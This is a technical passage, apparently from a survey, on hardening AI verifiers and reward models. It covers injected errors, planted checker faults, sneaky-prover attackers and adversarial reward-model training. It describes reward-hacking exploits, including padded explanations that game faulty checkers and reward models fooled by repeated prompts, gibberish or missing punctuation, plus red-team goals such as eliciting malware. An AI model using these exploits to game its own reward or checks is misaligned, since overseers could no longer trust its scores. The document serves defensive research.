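Novelty rewards, archives and populations all rely on a search that must find an exploit before the verifier can train on it. A developer can skip the search by inserting errors into correct solutions. The errors can come from a program, a language model given a list of error types, or people editing by hand. The developer then knows what is wrong with each solution and where.

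### From a correct solution to a labelled wrong one

Suppose a tap runs at 12 litres a minute for 2 hours and 15 minutes, and the problem asks for the total. A correct solution converts the time to 135 minutes, multiplies by 12 and gets 1,620 litres. To turn such solutions into training data, a developer would:

1. Choose the error types. For the invented maths verifier, there could be one type for each of its five weaknesses. The rows of an archive over error types can serve as the list.
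2. Insert an error and redo everything after it. A unit rule might add 2 and 15 to get 17 minutes, so the next line must multiply 17 by 12 and get 204 litres. If it still used 135, the verifier could spot the clash without checking any units.
3. Confirm that the result is wrong. Some insertions change nothing. An early rounding, for example, can disappear when the problem asks for a rounded answer.
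4. Remove telltale traces. If a language model rewrites the wrong solutions, it should rewrite the correct ones too, or the verifier may learn to recognise the rewriting.
5. Balance the wrong solutions against correct ones. If half the training set is correct and the five error types are equally common, each makes up 10 per cent.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automated most of this for verifiers that score each step of a solution. They began with chains of formal logic that a symbolic prover had checked. A template changed one step, and the prover recomputed the later steps as if the changed one were true. If the false conclusion still followed from the earlier steps, they discarded the example. For structural errors, such as using a rule backwards, they instead checked the direction or order of the reasoning. They then translated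 the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language, using the same names and setting for both.

Ready-made lists of error types also exist. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for step-level verifiers, has 6,216 samples, with errors such as redundant steps and steps that contradict earlier ones. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model wrote the errors and people checked them.

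### Tampering by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, an early large-scale use of inserted errors. CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, read code and wrote comments on the problems it found. It closely resembled a verifier, though it didn't return a score.

Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle bug. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, which gave the team a reference for judging the critiques. The contractors could query a critic model, and the team asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The team updated the critic twice during the collection, so later bugs were checked against a better critic.

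McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tampered code from untouched code, to check whether the tampering left obvious traces. Small classifiers did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size. Even a small model should have detected an obvious trace.

Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. Having a label known to be correct may therefore have mattered as much as the bugs themselves.

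Inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than natural ones, which affected what CriticGPT learned. Before a search procedure was used to lengthen its critiques, it learned to leave out of them many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This resembles narrow patching, except that the contractors' habits determined which errors were common. CriticGPT still had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of compute.

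### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

Rules can also produce edits that shouldn't change a verdict. These are useful for the correct half of the training set and for exposing a verifier that relies on appearance.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to a standard test of reward models, in which the model must prefer the better of two answers. Some added quotation marks or typing errors, and others paraphrased the text. In the maths part of the original test, every right answer was in a box and every wrong one followed a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73. A verifier trained on data with the same telltale formatting could learn to look for the box.

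They then trained a reward model on paraphrases alone. For a prompt x, an answer y with human score s, and a paraphrase y′ of the answer, the model minimised the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α · (RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))²

where RM is the model's score. The second term penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, and α sets the size of the penalty.

On chat questions, the other transformations lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 15.9 points and this model's by 8.3. On coding and arithmetic, the drop shrank from 21.9 points to 16.6. So training on one kind of surface change helped with others. But accuracy on the original chat questions fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent, and on safety questions the new model did slightly worse even on the transformed versions. These experiments test only surface diversity, because none of the transformations introduces a new kind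 of error.

### Whether the lessons carry over to natural errors

A verifier in use will mostly encounter mistakes that nobody inserted. Chi and Wang tested a verifier based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on maths solutions containing models' own mistakes. They report F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a verifier both finds the errors and doesn't flag correct work. The average rose from 4.1 without their training to 10.0 after 5,000 synthetic examples and 19.2 after 20,000, which is still poor, although the smaller training set lowered the score on one group of olympiad problems. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

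A more complete list of errors may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models, as solvers rather than verifiers, to notice and correct errors inserted into their own working. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes that models make, such as dropping a carry, and wrote rules to imitate them. To check the rules, they took 100 natural mistakes from each model and used the rules to generate 10,000 errors at the same point in the working. The rules exactly reproduced between 95 and 99 per cent of the natural mistakes.

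Even so, the models noticed natural errors much less often than inserted ones.

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 4 × 4 Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context, so the errors used in training must match natural ones in where they occur as well as in what they look like. A rule drops a carry at a random place, while a model drops one where the sum makes that mistake likely. The natural errors also came from models with the same starting weights as the verifier, and a model may be especially bad at spotting the kind of mistake it makes itself. If so, a verifier from a different model family might miss fewer of them. Asking a language model to insert the errors did not help in early trials,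 since it often announced that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one. The developer could instead train a model to write wrong steps, but that would mean training an attacker again.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, obtained labels known to be correct without inserting errors. They had language models attempt formal logic and theorem-proving tasks, then used software that checks such reasoning exactly to mark each step right or wrong, so the errors were the models' own. They fine-tuned two step-level verifiers on 40,000 of these steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on natural errors in ordinary maths solutions. AUROC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, rose from 67.4 to 77.3 per cent for the verifier based on Llama 3.1 and from 75.9 to 85.8 per cent for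 the one based on Qwen 2.5.

These gains can't be compared directly with Chi and Wang's, because the measures differ. Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. One of the hardened verifiers marked down a solution for rounding 5.444… to 5.44 in passing, which most people would allow. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong steps did not prevent this, so the correct examples should include some harmless informality.

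### Planting faults in an exact checker

Inserting errors into solutions gives the verifier examples to learn from. An experimenter can also insert faults into a checker to see what a model trained against it will exploit. Egashira and colleagues did this with arithmetic, using both faults that made the checker accept wrong answers and faults that made it reject right answers in a common format.

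*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from answers to explanations. Its tasks use access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A model must explain a decision by citing features, and the exact score falls if it cites ones that don't matter or omits ones that do.

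They then made seven faulty checkers, each with one kind of flaw, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every explanation, but its scores were not used in training. The model's true score before training was 0.731. The audit column gives the chance, measured before training, that a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. Where there are two scores, they come from two random seeds.

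| What the checker rewards | Audit | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact explanations | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the features that matter, however many others are cited | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Only the right decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Exact explanations, with 15% of features misread at random | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
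| Exact explanations, with some features treated as interchangeable | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

Only the second and third checkers led the model to cheat, which it did by padding its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Meanwhile, the second checker's own score reached 0.940. Padding was also the main exploit that Shihab and Afrin found in a learned verifier. The checker that looked only at the decision was the least informative. It gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the model received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

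Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the harm as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the audit figure, measured on the training tasks, and u is the share of steps that gave the model any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that score explanations too generously on average and 0.77 for those that score them too harshly. On a second implementation both constants were far smaller, though generous checkers again did more harm. Gupta and Joshi reach a compatible conclusion from their survey, where most of the conflicting results on flawed verifiers reconcile once the type of error is taken into account.

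### Measuring what share of the weaknesses an attacker finds

Both experiments used one planted fault at a time, and neither hardened a verifier. An experimenter could extend the method by planting, say, 20 faults at once. For every wrong solution that the faulty checker accepts, the experimenter would switch the faults off one by one to see which of them caused the checker to accept it. An attacker that has exploited 13 of the 20 faults has found 65 per cent of the planted weaknesses, however it words its attacks. The experimenter could also use this percentage to test whether a measure that is easier to compute, such as attack diversity retention, tracks the number of weaknesses found.

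Planted weaknesses could give a rough estimate of how many natural ones exist. Suppose an attacker finds 8 of 20 planted weaknesses and 6 natural ones. If it finds both kinds equally easily, those 6 are about 40 per cent of the natural weaknesses, so there are about 15 in total and about 9 are still undiscovered. If the planted ones are easier to find, the true total is higher.

An attacker's share means little until the attacker is competent, so a low share doesn't always indicate a lack of variety. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replications, the model barely exploited a generous checker when the model's initial score was 0.672 (damage of 0.017), but did so when more preliminary training had raised that score to 0.764 (damage of 0.087).

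An experiment that also tests hardening needs faults in the verifier's weights, where training can remove them. An experimenter could create such a fault by fine-tuning the verifier on unit errors labelled as correct. Hardening would not remove a fault created by a separate rule that overrides the verifier's score.

### How many distinct cases to generate

A program can generate new problems almost without limit, but the benefit varies. Chi and Wang's average score nearly doubled as the number of examples grew from 5,000 to 20,000. But Kamoi and colleagues' verifiers picked the best of several solutions about as well with 10,000 steps as with 40,000.

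Arunkumar and colleagues generated their policies with a program, so they could vary the number of distinct environments. They trained one model on a single policy and others on twelve, then tested all of them on real policies with unfamiliar features. The model trained on one policy scored 0.750, and those trained on twelve scored 0.740 and 0.745. However, a model without this training scored 0.728, and the margins of error overlapped throughout. Training barely helped on this test, so the test was unlikely to show a benefit from more varied training.

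Training a verifier on more kinds of task may help more than training it on more examples of one kind. Kamoi and colleagues' verifier did better on three unfamiliar tasks when it had trained on both logic and theorem proving. On ordinary logic and maths problems, though, training only on the matching task worked better.

### Before or after a trained attacker

Errors generated by rule can't collapse onto a few types, because the developer sets the share of each type directly. In the invented example, missing cases can stay at 10 per cent of the training set even if the verifier accepts unit errors three times as often. But rules produce only the errors on the list, and they don't change as the verifier improves.

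The developer can adapt rule-based errors to the current verifier by keeping only the inserted errors it accepts, as OpenAI's contractors did with its critic. This filter brings back some of the imbalance between error types. At the invented acceptance rates, equal numbers of insertions would leave six times as many unit errors as mismatched equations. The developer can fix this by setting a quota for each type. Collecting 1,000 accepted errors of each type would take about 22,500 insertions, and more as the verifier improves.

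No experiment described here tests whether rule-generated errors or a trained prover should come first, but rules seem the better starting point when a verifier still makes known, crude mistakes. Fixing those first takes little effort, and it stops a sneaky prover from using its training to find exploits that the developer could have listed. If the verifier becomes so strict that a new prover almost never succeeds, the prover has too few successes to learn from, so the developer should start its training against an earlier copy of the verifier.

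Rules are also useful after a trained attacker has run, because they can generate more examples of the errors it found. If a prover finds that the verifier overlooks missing cases, a developer can write a rule that deletes a case from any solution with several, and apply it to thousands of problems. Those examples stay in the training set after the prover has switched to other exploits. The developer still needs to check the altered solutions for telltale traces, since an error copied from one prover can carry that prover's style.

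## Setting the balance between attack strength and attack diversity

Training on an attack that the verifier already rejects improves it little, because its error on that attack is already small. Training on successful attacks improves it more, but a thousand that use the same exploit help roughly as much as one. A developer therefore wants attacks that succeed for many different reasons. Most ways of getting variety lower the success rate, so a developer with a fixed budget has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

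### Spending 1,000 attempts

The invented verifier has weaknesses A to E, and accepts solutions that exploit them 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. Suppose that a developer can make 1,000 attempts, and that training the verifier on 50 successful attacks against a weakness closes it. The counts below are averages.

A collapsed attacker writes only A. It gets its 50 successes after about 83 attempts, which closes A. The other 917 attempts fail, so it closes only one weakness.

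An attacker that divides its attempts equally makes 200 on each of the five weaknesses, which produces 120, 80, 60, 40 and 20 successes. That closes A, B and C but not the other two, and about 225 of the attempts go to weaknesses that have already closed.

An attacker that aims for 50 successes on each weakness in turn needs about 83 attempts for A, 125 for B, 167 for C and 250 for D. Those 625 attempts close the first four weaknesses. E needs another 500, for a total of 1,125, so the budget runs out when the attacker is about 12 successes short of its target on E.

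This last attacker writes only one exploit at a time, so it would count as collapsed on a diversity measure. Yun and colleagues' resets push an attacker towards the same pattern.

Few developers can aim that precisely, because they don't know all the weaknesses. A softer rule gives each exploit a share of the attempts proportional to exp(s / T), where s is its success rate and T is a temperature. A low T concentrates attempts on the most successful exploit, and a high T makes the shares nearly equal.

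| Plan | Success rate against the original verifier | Weaknesses closed by 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to close all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 60% | 1 | Never |
| T = 0.1 | 56% | 1 | About 90,000 |
| T = 0.2 | 47% | 2 | About 11,000 |
| T = 0.5 | 38% | 3 | About 4,100 |
| Equal shares | 32% | 3 | 2,500 |
| One weakness at a time | 24% | 4 | 1,125 |

In this table, the plans with lower success rates close more weaknesses. The boundaries are slightly inexact because the number of successes varies by chance. At T = 0.1, B gets 45 successes on average but would reach 50 about a quarter of the time. At T = 0.5, C gets 54 on average but would fall short of 50 about as often.

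No temperature closes D within the budget, because its share of attempts can't exceed 20 per cent, which yields 40 successes. A developer might then favour the weaker exploits, giving each a share inversely proportional to its success rate. Every weakness then gets 44 successes in 1,000 attempts, which isn't enough to close any of them. All five would close together at 1,125 attempts, so equalising successes is a bad plan for anyone who may have to stop early.

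### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and real weaknesses fade gradually. A verifier might need twenty examples to learn to check units and thousands to learn to check whether an equation matches the words of a problem. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can produce any exploit on request. A trained attacker has to find the exploit first, and finding one that works 10 per cent of the time may take more attempts than the 500 needed to close it. Errors generated by rule come closest to being available on request.

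The five weaknesses don't interact in the example. In practice, closing A might weaken B, or the verifier might forget A while it learns about D. The example also has no solutions that exploit two weaknesses at once.

Disturbances can cause more failures in combination than their separate effects would predict. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, success rates ranged from 69.6 to 99.2 per cent under certain single disturbances, but from 9.2 to 12.9 per cent under three combinations of them. If failures were independent, a combination of three disturbances would leave a success rate of about 34 per cent even if each had the lowest single rate. Similarly, a verifier that catches unit errors and padding separately may still accept a padded solution that contains a unit error.

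Finally, the calculation ignores correct solutions. A verifier could close all five weaknesses by rejecting everything.

### A diversity reward that helped one run and ruined another

Experiments with trained attackers give less clear-cut results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker on 15 goals, such as getting a chat model to produce insults or Windows product keys. They tested it on those goals and on six others, including eliciting malware and code that imports nonexistent packages.

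Without a diversity reward, their best attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the training goals, up from 34 per cent before training. On the unfamiliar goals it succeeded 29 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some of the unfamiliar goals peaked earlier.

They then added a diversity term to the reward. They collected a fixed reference set of attacks from the untrained attacker, and gave each new attack a higher reward the less its embedding resembled those of the reference attacks on average. This term had the same weight as the reward for success.

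In one configuration, which trained the attacker for one pass against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, the term slightly lowered success on the training goals and raised it on the unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained attacker's. In another configuration, which had produced the best attacker without the term, training broke down and success on the training goals became extremely low. Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't explain the breakdown. They suggest that more tuning might prevent it, but they lacked the computing power to try other weights. Every result comes from a single run.

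The size of the success reward may have mattered. The description of the two diversity experiments gives it as 0.2, while the main account of the best settings gives it as 1.0. The 0.2 may be a mistake, but if it is correct, a novelty term of equal weight could easily have outweighed success.

It is also unclear what kind of variety the term added. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they could not identify any new features in those trained with it. Because the reference set was fixed, an attacker could also earn the reward indefinitely by repeating one new exploit, a loophole that He and colleagues closed by rebuilding their dictionary. The improvement was on new goals, which is weak evidence about new weaknesses. Padmakumar and colleagues did not harden a model on the attacks, so it is unknown whether the more varied set would have made a better defence.

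Their results also don't support a fixed trade-off between strength and diversity. Across the attackers trained without the term, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse successful attacks, so a weak attacker isn't necessarily a diverse one. Diversity doesn't guarantee strength either, since Tava's attacker with the halved learning rate stayed diverse early on partly because it had learned so little.

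### The price of covering several kinds of attack at once

Researchers who work on image classifiers have studied the defender's side of this balance for longer. They group attacks by how and how much an attacker may alter an image. One kind changes every pixel very slightly. Another limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. A third rotates and shifts the image.

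Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, hardened classifiers of small colour photographs against the first two kinds of attack. A classifier trained only on slight changes everywhere classified 71.0 per cent of images correctly under that kind of attack, but only 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose either kind for each image. Training on both kinds raised accuracy against the attacker with a choice to 59.4 per cent, and training on whichever attack was stronger for each image raised it to 61.1 per cent. A classifier trained only on the other kind scored 66.2 per cent against that kind. If covering both kinds had not reduced accuracy, a single classifier could therefore have reached 66.2 per cent, about five points above the best result.

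They also proved that, at least in a simple artificial task, a classifier can't resist certain pairs of attacks at once. One feature of each input carries a strong signal about the right answer, and many other features each carry a faint one. The first attack changes every feature slightly, which can reverse all the faint signals. The second makes one large change, which can reverse the strong signal. Whether a classifier relies on the strong feature or the faint ones, one of the attacks can fool it, and its average accuracy across the two is no better than guessing.

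Hardening a classifier against two kinds of attack can still leave it vulnerable to mixtures of them. A classifier hardened on slight changes and rotations scored 65.7 per cent when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0 per cent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

Training on the strongest attack for each image targets worst-case robustness directly, but it is hard to tune. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) compared it with training on the average of three kinds of attack. On colour photographs, strongest-attack training scored 34.9 per cent against the worst of the three, and average training scored 40.6 per cent. On handwritten digits, strongest-attack training did better, at 42.1 per cent to 34.9, but only a tenth of the settings tried for it scored above 40 per cent. The paper's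 own method builds one attack from all three kinds, choosing at each step whichever kind does the most damage. It scored 47.0 per cent on the photographs and 58.4 per cent on the digits.

Later results narrow those gaps. The table gives accuracy on colour photographs, from a comparison in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024). *RAMP* took all but the last row from earlier work.

| Training mix | Unaltered images | Worst of three kinds of attack |
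|---|---|---|
| One kind drawn at random each time | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| All three kinds, averaged | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| Strongest of the three | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| Maini and colleagues' combined attack | 81.1% | 43.9% |
| Jiang and Singh's method | 81.2% | 44.6% |

Here, training on the strongest attack improved worst-case results by about four points but lowered results on unaltered images by about four. Choosing one kind of attack at random for each image worked as well as averaging over all the kinds, and it requires only one attack per image.

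Gains since then have been small. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits parts of a classifier into specialists for different attacks and adds a router that sends each image to one of them. Its worst-case accuracy was 2.37 and 2.13 points higher than the best rival's on two image datasets. The router is also a new target, because an attacker may be able to make it send an image to the wrong specialist.

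Research on image classifiers offers some direct support for varied attackers. Jiang and Singh tested classifiers on six kinds of alteration that none had trained on, such as artificial fog. Classifiers hardened on one kind of attack withstood all six alterations on 12.8 to 19.1 per cent of images, compared with 21.9 to 26.1 per cent for those hardened on several kinds. Average accuracy across the six rose only slightly, from 46 or 47 per cent to 49 or 51 per cent. Varied attacks mainly improved worst-case accuracy, so a test of average accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

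Covering several weaknesses may involve less of a trade-off for a verifier than for an image classifier, since checking units doesn't obviously interfere with checking for missing cases. A trade-off seems more likely when the verifier relies on cues such as length. For example, a verifier that learns to mark down long solutions will resist padding, but it may then favour short solutions that leave out a case.

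### Setting the weight on novelty

In the sneaky prover's reward, w · v · (1 + λN), λ is the weight on novelty. While attack A still works, a brand-new attack B earns a higher reward than A once λ passes 0.5. The threshold is 1 for C, 2 for D and 5 for E. Each switch makes the prover's attacks weaker, and with E it succeeds a sixth as often as with A.

Once the verifier blocks A, the prover compares the other exploits with B, and the λ needed falls to 0.33 for C, 1 for D and 3 for E. Once A, B and C are all blocked, E needs only λ = 1. Hardening the verifier more often therefore provides some of the same diversity as the novelty reward, without rewarding weak attacks.

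A λ of around 1 seems a reasonable start, with hardening that continues until the verifier blocks the current exploit. The developer can raise λ if the most common exploit keeps growing, and lower it if the success rate gets too low for the prover to learn from. With GRPO groups of 16, the prover learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails. That happens in 19 per cent of groups when 10 per cent of attacks succeed, 44 per cent when 5 per cent succeed, and 85 per cent when 1 per cent succeed. Keeping the success rate above about 5 per cent would leave more than half the groups informative. Padmakumar and colleagues' breakdown is a good reason to test the weight in a short run first, and to keep a checkpoint from before the change.

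### Filling the verifier's training batches

The verifier's training data doesn't have to contain attacks in the same proportions as the prover's output. At T = 0.1, the 1,000 attempts yield about 496 successes with A, 45 with B, 12 with C, 3 with D and perhaps one with E. A batch of 250 drawn at random from these successes would contain about 223 examples of A and one or two of D.

Drawing 50 attacks from each exploit instead would balance the batch but add no new attacks. Each of the three D attacks would appear about 17 times, and the verifier might memorise them. A developer can limit how often each attack repeats and fill the remaining places with rule-generated errors of the same type.

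Balancing also depends on having the right categories. Before drawing equally from each archive cell, the developer should therefore use the patch test to merge cells that share a weakness.

Drawing attacks in proportion to each exploit's current success rate focuses training where the verifier is weakest. Concentrating on the exploits with the highest rates resembles training on the strongest attack. *S2O* (2026) points out, for images, that accuracy against all attacks at once can't exceed accuracy against the most damaging one. A compromise is to draw half the attacks equally across exploits and half in proportion to success rate, measured on attacks kept out of training. No published comparison tests this mix on a verifier.

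Old exploits should stay in the training batch permanently. Jiang and Singh took a classifier hardened against slight changes across the whole image and trained it for one pass on attacks with a limited total change. It lost much of its earlier robustness, even when training drew at random from both kinds of attack. They reduced this forgetting by adding a penalty. For images that the classifier still got right under the old attack, the penalty pulls its predictions under the new attack towards those under the old one. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also treats forgetting as an important problem when attacks arrive one after another.

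The weighting of past rounds therefore matters more as rounds accumulate. Under Kim and Lee's doubling rule, the original provers' share of the data falls to 1 in 63 by round 5, while equal shares would give them one-sixth. Neither rule accounts for whether the verifier still resists the old exploits. A more direct method would be to give every known exploit a small fixed share, retest all of them after each round, and raise the share of any that start to succeed again.

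Making half of the training solutions correct is a common choice. Kirchner and colleagues did this, and Kamoi and colleagues did the same for individual steps. None of the experiments described here varied this share for a verifier. The main danger is that the share in training differs from the share in use. Suppose a verifier learns to give accurate probabilities when half the solutions are correct. If 80 per cent of solutions are correct in use, a solution that it scores at 0.5 has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. A threshold of 0.5 would then reject a lot of good work, so the developer should set the threshold on a sample that matches the intended use.

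Ordinary training before hardening may also help. Jiang and Singh found that training a classifier for 50 passes over unaltered images before hardening improved its accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. This suggests training a verifier to judge ordinary solutions accurately before exposing it to any attacker.

### Limiting how much correct work the verifier rejects

Hardening can make a model useless while it still looks secure. He and colleagues' agents, for example, stopped finishing ordinary tasks. The developer can guard against this by limiting the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. When the verifier supplies rewards, the developer can base that limit on Gupta and Joshi's margin, 1 − a − b, where a is now the acceptance rate of the most successful exploit and b is still the share of correct solutions rejected.

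Suppose the invented verifier rejects 10 per cent of correct solutions at first. With A open, the margin is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. A round of hardening closes A but raises wrong rejections to 20 per cent. B is then the best exploit, and the margin rises to 0.4. A second round closes B and C but raises wrong rejections to 45 per cent. The best exploit now succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, but the margin falls to 0.35. On this measure, the developer should keep the first round and discard the second, or repeat it with more correct solutions included.

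The margin does not show whether the wrong rejections are concentrated on one kind of solution. If they all fall on solutions that use an unusual but valid method, the model in training will learn to avoid that method. The developer should therefore measure b separately for each kind of correct solution and apply the limit to the kind with the worst value.

The test set has to be large enough to detect a breach of the limit. If the verifier's true rate of rejecting correct solutions is 10 per cent, measuring it on 200 correct solutions gives a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which is too noisy to enforce a limit of two extra points. With 2,000 solutions, the error is about 0.7 points. If the verifier breaches the limit, the threshold adjustment from the patch test will show how much of its apparent robustness came only from being stricter.

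## Judging the results on verifiers and reward models

Most of the hardening experiments described so far protected chat models, agents or image classifiers. Fewer studies hardened a verifier, a reward model or a model judge. These studies consistently found that training on attacks helps against attacks similar to those used in training. They give much less evidence on whether varied attacks help more than the same number of attacks that resemble each other. A clean test would compare hardening runs that use the same number of attacks, equally effective against the original verifier, and differ only in how many weaknesses those attacks exploit.

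### Attackers trained against the verifier

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, hardened a verifier that scores each step of a maths solution. Their method, APRM, trains a generator and a verifier in turns, five updates each. Both start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The generator takes a correct step and rewrites it, and its reward depends on the result:

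- +1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it
- 0 if the new step is wrong and the verifier catches it
- −1 if the new step is still correct

A program decides whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original using algebra, test values and units. It only considers rewrites that are close to the original in length and wording.

Each player's objective also contains two terms meant to prevent collapse:

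expected reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + c · H(π)

The two terms are an entropy bonus and a penalty on drift from the starting model π₀ (the closeness penalty). Juneja and colleagues prove that, with the closeness penalty, the generator's best policy gives every output a nonzero probability, and they conclude that it can't collapse.

The proof rules out very little in practice. Both τ and c are set to 0.01, and with both terms the best policy writes an output with probability proportional to π₀^½ · exp(V / 0.02), where V is the output's expected reward. Exploits A and B from the invented verifier succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time, so a generator that started out equally likely to write either would end up writing A e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times for every B. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and V changes as the verifier learns, but a probability above zero can still mean too few examples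 to be useful.

Juneja and colleagues also removed the entropy bonus, and the average accuracy of a solver guided by the verifier fell from 85.2 to 80.9 per cent. This is one of the few experiments on a verifier that removes a source of variety. However, the bonus applied to the verifier as well as the generator, and they attribute its benefit to steadier training. They did not measure whether the generator's errors became less varied without it.

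Half of the steps the verifier trained on were correct ones from the dataset. The other half were errors from the current generator and its earlier versions. The earlier versions serve the same purpose as the pool of past provers that Kirchner and colleagues used.

The main result is a gain in solver accuracy of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival verifier, ReST-MCTS, averaged over five maths benchmarks and four solvers. The solver is a separate language model that gets up to five attempts at each step while the verifier checks its work. Its mistakes aren't designed to fool the verifier, so the gain doesn't show how the verifier would fare against a new sneaky prover. The exact size of the gain is also doubtful. One of the averages for ReST-MCTS is 72.6, although a method that it beats on four of the five benchmarks averages 80.2. If every benchmark counts equally, the individual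 scores give a gain of about 2.3 points.

The gain was largest, at 5.3 points, on a benchmark of problems unlike those in training. A plain-language summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes this as evidence that the verifier generalises to new kinds of errors, but unfamiliar problems can contain familiar errors. The verifier's mistakes are better evidence, and they are less encouraging. It repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate term by term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such errors. If so, the verifier missed them because it was trained on few of them.

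Reward models for chatbots raise a further problem, because there is no answer key to show that a highly scored answer is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model in its place. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning on

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the score from the target and R₂ the score from the second model. The attacker earns this only if R₁ rates the answer above what an ordinary chatbot's answer to the same prompt gets on average. Otherwise its reward is much lower. Bukharin and colleagues chose λ from 8, 10 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model strongly dislikes. As they acknowledge, this misses any weakness that the two models share.

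Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large public reward models. When human judges compared the attacks with ordinary answers, the attacks succeeded in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases. The example attacks exploited a different flaw in each model. One model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others. This is consistent with an attacker that settles on whichever flaw earns the most reward from each target, though Bukharin and colleagues did not count how many different exploits it found.

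Bukharin and colleagues hardened smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an attack, and retrained from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A chatbot trained on the hardened model's scores also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. But they retested the hardened models only against the same attack, Adv-RM, so other exploits might still work.

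Their most relevant finding for diversity is that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting chatbot worse. They suspect that the attacks were too alike and that the reward model overfitted to them. That fits the idea of narrow patching, but they varied only the number of attacks. They could have tested this explanation with a more varied set of the same size.

Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to step-level verifiers to compare it with their own method, APRM. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, accuracy averaged 76.1 per cent with Adv-RM, 83.0 with APRM, and 77.2 with a vote among the solver's own answers. We can't tell from this comparison whether APRM's attacks were more varied, because the two methods also differ in how they label errors and in whether the attacker keeps adapting.

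### Attacks found without training an attacker

REFORM, from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trains no attacker. It uses the reward model to steer another model's writing. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each point it takes that model's likeliest next tokens and picks the token t that maximises

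r(x, text so far + t) + α · log π(t)

Here r is the reward model's score and π is the probability the language model gives to the token. Because a badly trained model proposes every token, the answer should stay bad while its score climbs. A reverse search starts from a well-trained model and looks for good answers with low scores. Sneaky provers don't look for these answers, which correspond to a verifier's wrong rejections.

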